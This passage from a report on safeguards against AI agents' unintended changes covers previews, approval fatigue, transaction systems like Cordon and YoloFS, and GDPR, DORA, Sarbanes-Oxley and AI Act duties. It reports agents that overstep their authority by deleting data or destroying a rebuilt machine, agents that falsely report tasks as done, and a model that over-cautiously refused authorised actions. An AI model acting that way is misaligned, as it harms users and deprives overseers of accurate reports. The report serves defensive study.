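| Separate backups | Any wrong change to the company's own records | Whatever has left the company | Storage, repair work, loss of newer entries |
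| Check afterwards | Reveals all six kinds if the check is broad enough | Harm done before the check | A written list of what should and shouldn't change |

### Permissions and rules

The agent's job includes deleting accounts, so its login must allow that. Narrow permissions could still keep the agent away from payments and staff records, but they would not stop it from deleting the wrong Keller account. Kaya and colleagues' restricted login similarly allowed most mass row deletions.

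A rule about the data can be more precise. Most databases support foreign keys, which link a row in one table to a row in another. The retailer can link payments to customers so that the database blocks the deletion of any customer who has a payment. But if the link is set to "cascade" instead, the database deletes the linked rows as well, so the agent's request would also erase the record of Maria's payment.

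*Soteria* (2026) extends such rules to any tool. Each tool has a precondition, which checks the inputs of a call, and a postcondition, which checks the inputs and results. The retailer's deletion tool might require an account number instead of a name, and a result that shows exactly one deleted account. Deleting Maria's live account would still satisfy both conditions. With a rule about the whole run, such as "look up an account's orders before deleting it", the agent would at least see the paid order.

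A company that doesn't want to write these rules exactly could describe its policies in English and have a language model judge each request, but this worked poorly in a test by Ang and colleagues. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 database queries with a very simple policy, such as keeping an average quantity below 30. The models' F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.4, and each check took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. When they built the policies into the queries instead, five database systems enforced them with almost no extra running time.

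### Previews

Before deleting anything, the harness could show the employee a list of what the deletion would affect or trigger: 23 records, one paid order, one refund of £640 and one email. An employee who expected the account to be empty would notice that it wasn't. But a preview that only counts rows would leave out the refund and the email, because the business rule would not have run yet. To find them, the harness would have to try the deletion on a copy of the system with business rules switched on and outgoing messages switched off.

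Some databases can make copies, called branches, that share unchanged data with the original. Ang and colleagues tested five databases on work in which agents create, change and compare large numbers of branches. None completed the test. In one experiment with 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% before reaching its branch limit, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours. Neon also needed 43 times as much storage for some of the work. These results are relevant to agents that explore hundreds of alternatives, but much less relevant to a retailer that needs one copy to preview one deletion.

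A preview can also go out of date. If Maria orders a chair after the employee has read the preview but before the deletion runs, the agent will delete an order that nobody reviewed. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with cloud resources. One agent is trying to destroy a virtual machine permanently while another is trying to destroy and rebuild it. The first agent's request fails because the other has already destroyed the machine, so the first keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement. The paper's system, CloudWeaver, rechecks each operation against the current state just before sending it and locks the resources involved. A similar check would reject the retailer's deletion if the account had changed since the preview.

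### Approval fatigue

Gaps in user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few reports fall into both groups). Some users had switched to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

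These reports show how approval fails, but they can't establish how much automatic approval adds to the risk. If about 28% of all sessions run with automatic approval, about 80 of the 290 reports would involve it even if it added no risk.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge because they show a command but not its effects. In one example, a user wanted to replace a single word in a file. OpenAI's Codex asked permission to run a script of several commands and offered to stop asking about one of them in future. Accepting that offer would have let Codex edit any file with that command without asking again.

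Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an approval request name the specific action and its key details. For the retailer, that might be "Delete account 4471, Maria Keller, last order 3 May, £640 paid?" Asking less often also saves attention. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose that the harness postpone each outside request, continue any work that doesn't depend on it, and then ask about all the postponed requests together. In their example, this would combine four requests into one prompt.

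Even a clear prompt fails if the reviewer shares the agent's mistaken belief, as Grigorev did about `terraform destroy`.

### Agents that stop to ask

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a check that runs outside the model just before each tool call and makes the agent pause if something is missing. The first part looks for required details, such as an employee's number. The second confirms that the system is in the expected state, trying up to five times. The third uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user has authorised the action.

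The test used 144 simulated requests about personnel records and computer infrastructure. The agent should have paused on 120 of them because something was missing, and gone ahead with the other 24 because the user had supplied everything. Seven models attempted the requests with no safety policy, with written instructions to pause, and with the outside check. For four of the models, the table gives the share of hazardous actions stopped, then the share of authorised actions completed.

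| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o refuse 23 of the 24 authorised actions because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. An employee using that agent would soon try to switch the policy off. The outside check did better on both measures for most models, but Llama completed fewer authorised actions with it than without it.

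There were only 24 authorised requests, so the outcome of each one changes their rate by about four percentage points. All 144 requests came from 24 that people had written, so they are less varied than 144 separately written requests would be. The check didn't stop 9% to 13% of hazardous requests, but not all of these led to harmful actions, because some agents apparently declined without calling a tool.

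The check would probably not have saved Maria's account, because the agent supplied a valid account number, the account existed, and the employee had asked for a deletion. Pausing helps most when the agent or the harness can detect that something is missing. In the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents still made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs with unambiguous requests.

### Delays and backups

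A system can hide a deleted record and erase it later. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began applying its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs as well. That delay would have given Crane time to cancel the deletion.

In tests by Kaya and colleagues, ClickHouse's eight-minute delay prevented most permanent losses when recovery began within seconds, which offers some support for delays. But a delay protects only against mistakes that somebody notices in time. Drivers waiting at a car rental desk will reveal a missing database within a day, while Maria may not look for her account until her table fails to arrive.

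The retailer must also decide when its business rule runs. If the rule runs as soon as the system hides the order, the refund and the email go out immediately and the delay protects only the records. If the rule runs only when the system erases the order, the delay protects all three, but customers with a genuine cancellation would wait two days for their money.

Backups help for longer, and they reversed every scripted loss of protected records in Kaya and colleagues' tests. But an agent's command can make them inaccessible, as at PocketOS, and a backup command may fail without the agent noticing. Before an agent changes a file, the framework described in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) checks that an independent copy exists and matches the original byte for byte, even if the backup command has completed.

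The retailer would want to restore only Maria's 23 records and leave other customers' newer orders unchanged. A restored order would still lack a payment, because her £640 is being refunded.

### Checking the result

After the deletion, a simple test could check that exactly one account for Maria Keller remains. It would pass because the spare account is still there. The retailer also needs to test its invariants, and a test that every paid order stays on file until delivery would fail.

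*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) addresses agents that declare a task complete before the required state exists. Its system, SpecHarness, turns the checkable requirements in a task's instructions into a list of obligations. The agent can propose that the task is complete, but SpecHarness records it as complete only when it has the evidence each obligation requires. This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have deleted an account, but it would catch the loss of Maria's order only if the instructions required paid orders to be kept.

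Checking an agent's work after it acts can help people notice a mistake sooner, though it can't stop a refund that has already been issued. Earlier notice makes a delay before permanent deletion more useful, because people are more likely to catch a wrong deletion while they can still undo it.

### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction is a group of statements that either all take effect or all have no effect. If the power fails after the database has deleted ten of Maria's 23 records, the database restores those ten when it restarts. The retailer's harness could also delete the records inside a transaction, count them, and cancel the transaction before it commits (becomes final) if the count is higher than expected.

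However, a transaction guarantees only that a change is complete, so it can still commit a wrong deletion. Cancelling a transaction also reverses only changes in the database. If the business rule emails Maria before the transaction commits, cancelling restores her order but does not recall the email. The harness also cannot hold the transaction open all afternoon while an employee decides, because other users may be waiting for records the transaction has locked.

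Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an alternative for long-running work, the saga, in 1987. A saga splits the work into shorter transactions T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, each with a compensating step C₁, C₂, … Cₙ. If Tₖ₊₁ fails, the program runs Cₖ, then Cₖ₋₁, and so on back to C₁. The retailer's deletion might look like this:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Release the delivery slot | Book a new slot |
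| Delete the 23 records | Restore them from a saved copy |
| Refund £640 | Charge £640 again |
| Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the refund fails, the saga restores the records and books a new slot. Compensating steps can also fail, for example if the haulage firm has no slots left or Maria's bank declines the second charge. If the charge succeeds, it is a new payment, so her bank statement shows both the refund and the charge. Correcting the email likewise means sending her a second one. It makes sense to put the refund and the email last, after the other steps have succeeded.

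A saga starts compensating when a step fails. Every step in Maria's case succeeds, so someone would have to notice the mistake and start the reversal.

### How Cordon holds changes back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It sits between the agent and its tools and delays the task's effects until a program has checked them together.

1. In the prepare phase, it intercepts each tool call. Changes to local files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as though the changes were real. Messages, payments and other outgoing requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each change or request drew on.
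2. In the validate phase, it checks all of this against what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the organisation's policies.
3. In the last phase, it either commits or aborts. To commit, it copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outgoing requests. To abort, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the requests.

The condition for committing a task T is

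commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policies at time t. The task must satisfy all three, its outgoing effects (E) must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to reverse its file writes (W) and deletions (D).

Checking the changes together can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single call. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, so a defence that checked only the location would have allowed it. Cordon counted the files the command would delete and aborted because the number exceeded a limit.

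Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each contained a risky action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five only after the damage, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows cover five types of risk in equal numbers, so only nine involve mass deletion. The others involve leaked secrets and changes to sensitive settings. Because every workflow contained a violation, this test could not measure false alarms, so Chen and colleagues also ran parts of two standard tests of ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% on tau-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% on Terminal-Bench in both cases.

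When every risky action in the test was approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, 22.7% longer than the 25.6 seconds without it. Excluding the wait for approvals, tasks took about a quarter less time than without Cordon. Those figures imply that approval took only 12 or 13 seconds per task, but an employee in a meeting would take much longer.

In a separate test of recovery, Cordon reversed the file changes from five kinds of failed run in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. Also cleaning up those files allowed the work to continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

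Cordon would help Maria less. Its shadow copy covers files, so a request to the shop's database would presumably wait in the outbox as a single deletion, without showing the 23 records behind it. Once Cordon released the request, the business rule would send the refund and the email from inside the shop's software, where Cordon can't hold them. Chen and colleagues say their guarantees cover only effects the system can observe. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a request that may already have gone out unless it has an idempotency key or similar evidence that the first attempt failed.

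### Saving, staging and discarding

Three related systems also hold back or undo an agent's changes. YoloFS (Zhong and colleagues), a file system designed for agents, keeps every file change in a staging area until the user commits it. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the agent's files, running programs and outside services so that a user or the agent can return to it. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) discards an agent's failed steps before they can affect later ones.

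| System | Main test | Result | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 45 workflows with a risky action | Stopped 45, against 14 for older defences | 22.7% more time, including approvals |
| YoloFS | 11 commands with hidden damage | Agent reversed 8, and the user could reject the other 3 | File access within about 2% of normal speed |
| Planarian | 50 database tasks, 25 system administration and software tasks | Timed the saving and restoring of state | 1–3% more time |
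| Agentic Transaction | 104 data-analysis tasks | Score of 74.6, against 64.0 for Claude Code | 2.4 times as many code steps |

YoloFS gives the agent a list of changed files after each command. In each of the 11 tests, a routine command also did something destructive, such as a code formatter deleting documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tests. With YoloFS, it noticed from the list that something was wrong and restored the earlier state in eight tests, although nobody had told it to look for damage.

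In the other three tests, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. Deleting Maria's paid order could also look normal to an agent that was removing her account. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file would be harder to spot in a list of hundreds.

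YoloFS also reduced permission prompts, because it requires approval for access to a location instead of for each command. On 112 routine tasks, it averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Their success rates were almost the same, at 99% and 98%. Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4 prompts.

Planarian is the only one of the four that can restore a database after the change has taken effect. This is useful because restoring only the agent's own state would not have fixed most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Planarian sends each database request through a proxy, which turns the request into a transaction that saves the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows changed. To undo several requests, Planarian reverses them from last to first. The proxy rejects any request that it can't undo. The current version handles only SQL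 databases, so an agent with an email tool would have to send its messages outside Planarian.

Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which a shop can't guarantee. If the agent changes Maria's address and an employee then corrects it, undoing the agent's change could overwrite the correction. The evaluation measured how long it took to replay recorded runs, so it shows that the method takes little time but not how well it repairs a busy system. Agents also scored 15 times as high in a Mario game when they could return to saved states, but a shop can't go back and redo an afternoon's business in the same way.

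*Agentic Transaction* adapts four guarantees of database transactions to agents: a task takes effect completely or not at all, its result meets the requirements, tasks running at the same time don't interfere, and finished work survives a crash. The agent examines the data, writes code, checks the result, and tries again if the evidence looks weak. The gain over Claude Code shrank to 3.2 points with a stronger model, GLM-5.2, while the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In one of the six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when Sun and colleagues let failed steps stay in the agent's memory and workspace. This fits the evidence that agents keep building on early errors. But the tests measured the accuracy of data analysis and put no live business records at risk.

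### Undo contexts

All of these systems would work better if outside services reported to the agent which actions can be reversed. Gyawali and colleagues propose that each service offer an "undo" request alongside the normal one, and attach to every reply an undo context that includes whether the action can be undone, until when, and how to start. Some services might reverse an action but keep the payment. For example, a cloud provider could delete a machine that had run for an hour without refunding the charge.

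When one service calls others, it combines their answers and passes on the earliest deadline. Suppose the haulage firm can reinstate Maria's delivery until noon tomorrow and the card processor can stop the refund until 6 p.m. today. The shop's software would report a deadline of 6 p.m. today and add that nobody can undo the email. This would expose side effects that Cordon can't detect, because the software that causes them would have to declare them. A harness could then let the agent make changes with a distant deadline and ask for approval before allowing any others.

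The proposal would require every service in the chain to write and maintain its own undo routine, which is a practical obstacle. If even one service reported nothing, the combined deadline would be unreliable.

Gyawali and colleagues also criticise staging, because other programs can't see staged changes and users can't undo them once they're committed. They suggest applying changes to files immediately and keeping the old versions, so that a user can reverse one operation much later without reversing everything after it. If a later operation has changed the same file, the user has to resolve the conflict. They present both ideas as a design and don't evaluate them.

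### Measured benefits and untested claims

Experiments directly support permissions and backups, though mostly with small models and simulated shops. Checks outside the model also have measured benefits, but the same researchers usually designed both the checks and the hazards. The YoloFS tests support showing an agent the effects of its commands before they become final. Delayed deletion did well in one test with immediate recovery, and it would have helped in one incident. Planarian's figures support the claim that it adds little overhead. Undo contexts are supported only by argument.

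Human approval has the weakest evidence of these safeguards relative to how widely companies use it. In the tests of Cordon and YoloFS, fixed policies answered the approval prompts instead of people, and in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests a model judged whether the user had given permission. To measure the benefit of human approval, a study would need to give employees a mix of good and bad requests over several weeks and count how many bad ones they approve as they tire of the prompts.

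Adding safeguards may also help less than it seems to, because one can depend on another. If a preview and a reviewer each caught 80% of mistakes independently, only 4% would get past both. But the reviewer relies on the preview, and so will probably miss a refund that the preview leaves out. A backup in a separate account is more independent, because it can restore the data even when everybody has misunderstood the request.

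*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that, in tests on simulated projects, enforcing strict rules helped when failures were frequent and the recorded state was enough to identify them. Enforcement changed nothing when failures were rare, and could do harm when an action required judgement or the recorded state was wrong. The retailer's database can show that an account has a paid order, so a rule can reliably block the account's deletion, but deciding which of Maria's two accounts is the spare may require asking her.

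## When does an unintended change break a regulatory duty?

A company usually breaks a regulatory duty through an unintended change if it didn't have the controls that the law requires, or if it didn't report the damage in time. Most of the relevant laws don't distinguish between changes made by an employee, a script or an AI agent. They place duties on the organisation, and an agent can't take them over because it is not a legal person.

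A company with sound controls can therefore suffer a harmful change without breaking any of these laws, provided it makes the reports it owes. A company with poor controls can be in breach before its agent has made a single mistake. Some rules do concern the result itself. If a company must keep a record for seven years and an agent deletes the only copy in the second, good controls may reduce the penalty, but the record is still missing. (Who has to pay for the loss is a separate question.)

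### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on information about identifiable people. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of such data, or to unauthorised access. If the furniture retailer also sells in Ireland and its agent deletes 41 Irish orders containing names and addresses, that accidental loss can be a breach even if nobody stole the data.

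The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives accidental deletion as an example of a breach in its guidelines, although arguably there was no "breach of security" here because the agent used a valid login to do an assigned task. A single mistyped address is more naturally an accuracy problem, which the GDPR covers separately. It is unclear from the definition how many wrong edits by an agent would turn inaccurate data into a breach.

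What the company must do next depends on the likely effect on people. The right-hand column gives the rules EU governments want to introduce.

| Likely effect on people | Duty in December 2026 | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Record the breach internally | No notification |
| Some risk | Also notify the authority within 72 hours | No notification |
| High risk | Also tell the people affected without undue delay | Notify the authority within 96 hours and tell the people affected |

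Risk here means harm such as lost money, identity theft or a missed medical appointment. If the retailer restores the 41 orders within an hour and every sofa arrives on time, the risk is probably too small to require notification. A backup can therefore remove the duty to report the breach, but the retailer would still have to record it.

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, not when the change happens. A company that doesn't yet know everything can send the facts in stages, and one that misses the deadline must give reasons. Agents often report success after doing damage, so the company may not become aware of the breach until weeks later. This pushes back the deadline but also invites the authority to examine why nobody noticed. Article 32 also requires security measures suited to the risk, including the ability to restore data promptly after an incident. Failing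 to notify, or to take those measures, can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission proposed the looser rules in November 2025 in its digital omnibus package. According to LexBlog (2025), a company must now notify the authority unless a risk is unlikely, whereas the proposal would require notification only if a high risk is likely. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still apply.

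This is easy to get wrong because another part of the omnibus, which covers AI, became law in July 2026 but did not change the GDPR's deadline.

If the proposal passes, authorities will hear about fewer agent mistakes, because companies would no longer have to notify them of a deletion that moderately inconvenienced a few hundred customers. Such incidents would then be even harder to count.

### Banks and payment firms

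Financial firms in the EU, including banks, insurers, investment firms and payment firms, must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It regulates how they change their computer systems and what they report when something fails.

Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their systems in a controlled way. Supplementary rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and implement it. If an agent rewrote a business rule, judged its own work satisfactory and put it into production, the firm would lack that independent approval, even if the new rule worked as intended.

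These provisions cover changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Correcting a customer's address is ordinary use of a system and probably doesn't count as such a change, but altering the structure of the customer table probably does. The agent is also software, so a bank that replaces the model behind it has changed one of its systems and should presumably test the new version first. This is hard to do if a supplier updates the model on its own schedule.

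DORA's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker either. It covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its data or services. A firm must record all such incidents but report only the major ones. An incident without an intruder is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these six thresholds:

- **Customers and transactions.** It affects more than 10% of the customers who use the service, more than 100,000 customers, or more than 10% of the usual daily transactions. (There are similar tests for other financial firms and for especially important clients.)
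- **Reputation.** It attracts media coverage or repeated complaints, for example.
- **Time.** It lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than two.
- **Geography.** It affects at least two member states.
- **Data.** Damage to data harms the firm's business aims or its ability to meet its legal duties.
- **Cost.** It costs the firm more than €100,000.

A firm may have to report the same event under both the GDPR and DORA, to different authorities and on different forms. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* explains that the Commission wanted to route these reports, and those under several other laws, through a single EU platform. The Council prefers one entry point in each country, and neither version is law yet.

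### Company accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It applies to companies with shares listed in the United States, including many foreign ones. Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify the company's reports.

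The Act doesn't mention AI and doesn't prescribe particular software controls. Companies and auditors have settled on a familiar set for any system that feeds the accounts, such as those for orders, invoices, stock and payroll. An agent can undermine each of them:

- **Approval.** Somebody with the authority to do so approves a payment or a system change beforehand. Approval fatigue weakens this control if an agent asks too often.
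- **Separation of duties.** The person who adds a supplier shouldn't also be able to pay it. A single agent with both permissions removes that separation. Splitting the work between two agents restores it on paper, but if both run on the same model they may make the same mistake.
- **Audit logs.** The log shows who changed which figure and when. If an agent works through an employee's login, the log names the employee, and an auditor can't tell which entries a person made.

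An agent's mistake can reveal a material weakness even if it does not distort the published accounts. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or detected. Suppose the retailer is listed in New York and its agent refunds £500 where it owed £50. The £450 error is trivial, but if no limit or check would have stopped the agent from repeating it 20,000 times, the possible error is £9 million, and the auditor will consider that figure. The company might still avoid a finding of material weakness if a monthly comparison with the bank statement would have revealed the excess refunds before the accounts were published.

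Managers who find a material weakness can't describe the company's controls as effective, and they must disclose the weakness. Section 404 has no equivalent of the GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline, because the assessment is part of annual reporting.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

The most useful precedent for an agent's mistakes is an accident at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software, which used no AI, mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the accident in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

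1. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested the function.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did.
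4. On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and woke Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after the customers had received all their shares.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

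From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started there too.

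Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreeing to pay $12 million, far less than its trading loss, and to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

Most of those findings concern missing controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, no automatic stop at a firm-wide limit, no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC found that these failures existed by July 2011, more than a year before the accident. It also faulted Knight's response to an error in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system. Knight fixed that problem without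 reviewing its wider controls.

Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required certification that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an honest drafting error but still found a violation.

The unwanted trades also broke some rules directly. Many were short sales (sales of shares Knight didn't own), and the software neither labelled them as short nor arranged to borrow the shares. Knight hadn't intended to make the sales, but that was no defence. The SEC called the violations wilful, which in this field means only that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule.

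The case is a limited precedent because the rule applies only to brokers with market access, and a settlement doesn't test the SEC's reasoning in court. Power Peg was also a fixed program that would have failed a retest in 2005, whereas an agent can pass a test and still act differently later. A regulator applying the same standard to agents might therefore give more weight to the control Knight lacked at the point where orders leave the firm, a limit that stops orders regardless of what the upstream software does.

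### Supervisors on AI agents

Financial supervisors have so far mostly told firms that existing rules cover agents. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, says in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. These include Rule 3110, which requires brokers to have a supervisory system suited to their business.

The report's list of risks includes agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, FINRA mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. These are suggestions, and a firm could comply with Rule 3110 in other ways. But a firm with none of these measures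 would find it hard to explain, after an accident, how it had supervised the agent.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post for FINRA, Ruppert describes the kinds of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. One kind analyses the market and executes trades, which would raise issues similar to those in Knight's case. Ruppert states that the post creates no new requirements. The US Treasury has also backed a risk management framework for AI in finance, which Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) describes as guidance adapted from an existing government framework.

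Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, setting out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's message is that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Those managers could be held personally responsible, because British rules make named individuals answerable for particular parts of a financial firm.

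It is unclear whether any regulator has yet penalised a firm for an agent's unintended change. FINRA's guidance on agents and Ruppert's post cite no such case. A case could also be hard to recognise, because the penalty might be for weak controls, as Knight's was. If a company's agent wiped a customer table, the order against the company might focus on permissions and backups and mention the agent only in the account of the facts.

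### When an agent is "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act is the only law in this section written specifically for AI. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which most business agents are not. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* mentions biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the listed areas. Annex III also covers access to some essential services, such as credit.

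| Agent's intended job | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Correct customers' addresses | No |
| Delete unused cloud resources | Usually not |
| Detect payment fraud | Usually not |
| Rank job applicants | Yes |
| Decide on promotions or dismissals | Yes |
| Assess whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |

An exception covers systems in a listed area that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting application forms by date, unless they build profiles of people. A provider that relies on this exception has to document its reasons.

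This classification fits unintended changes poorly because it depends on what a system is for. The personnel agent that dismisses an employee when the manager only wanted advice is probably high-risk if its purpose is to advise on dismissals. It probably isn't if its purpose is to answer questions about holiday allowances, although a mistaken dismissal would hurt the employee just as much.

A company that uses an AI system in its work is a "deployer". Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to:

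- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- give competent, trained people the job of overseeing the system;
- make sure the input data they control is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
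- tell employees before using such a system at work.

A company can take on heavier regulatory duties without noticing. For example, if it uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it may become the "provider" of a high-risk system and have to meet the testing and documentation requirements for that role.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

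Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For agents, the exemption depends largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, many companies would lose the exemption within months, because they replace the model several times a year.

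Two lighter duties do apply in December 2026. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although under the July amendments they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have generally applied since 2 August, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Neither duty would have prevented any of the deletions described in this report, and neither requires companies to report when an agent damages records.

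### An error at 09:00

Suppose a payment firm in Dublin has 60,000 customers, all private individuals in Ireland. On Tuesday 1 December 2026 it asks an agent to put customers' phone numbers into a standard format.

| Time on Tuesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent misaligns two columns and gives 9,000 customers somebody else's bank account number. It reports success. |
| 09:40 | A customer complains that a payout hasn't arrived. |
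| 10:30 | An engineer confirms that the account numbers are wrong. |
| 11:00 | The firm stops all payouts. By now 140 of them, worth €63,000, have gone to the wrong people. |
| 13:30 | The firm restores the numbers from a backup and resumes payouts. |
| 14:00 | The firm classifies the incident as major. |

The firm became aware of the breach at 10:30, when it was reasonably certain what had happened. An authority might argue that it was aware at 09:40 if the complaint was clear enough, so a cautious firm would count from then. The case would be harder if the agent had logged at 09:01 that 9,000 numbers looked wrong and nobody had read the entry. The GDPR doesn't define awareness, and it has no rule on whether a company is aware of what its software has recorded.

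The incident is major under DORA because it disrupted payments and met two thresholds, by affecting 15% of customers and stopping the service for two and a half hours. The damage to the data probably meets a third. The firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying the incident and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so it can't gain much by delaying the classification.

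Assume that the firm sends this notification at 17:00 on Tuesday and its second report on Friday. These are the resulting duties:

| Duty | Deadline | Facts that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| First notification to the Central Bank of Ireland (DORA) | 18:00 Tuesday | The incident met fewer than two thresholds |
| Second report to the Central Bank (DORA) | 17:00 Friday, 72 hours after the first | The same |
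| Final report to the Central Bank (DORA) | 4 January, a month after the second | The same |
| Tell customers whose money is affected (DORA) | Without undue delay | The incident was not major, or affected nobody's money |
| Notify the Data Protection Commission (GDPR) | 10:30 Friday | The records weren't about identifiable people, or harm to them was unlikely |
| Tell the people affected (GDPR) | Without undue delay | A high risk to them was unlikely |
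| Assess the accounting controls (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Next periodic assessment | Neither the firm nor its parent is listed in the US |
| High-risk duties (AI Act) | None | Already absent: the job isn't in Annex III, and the duties haven't started |

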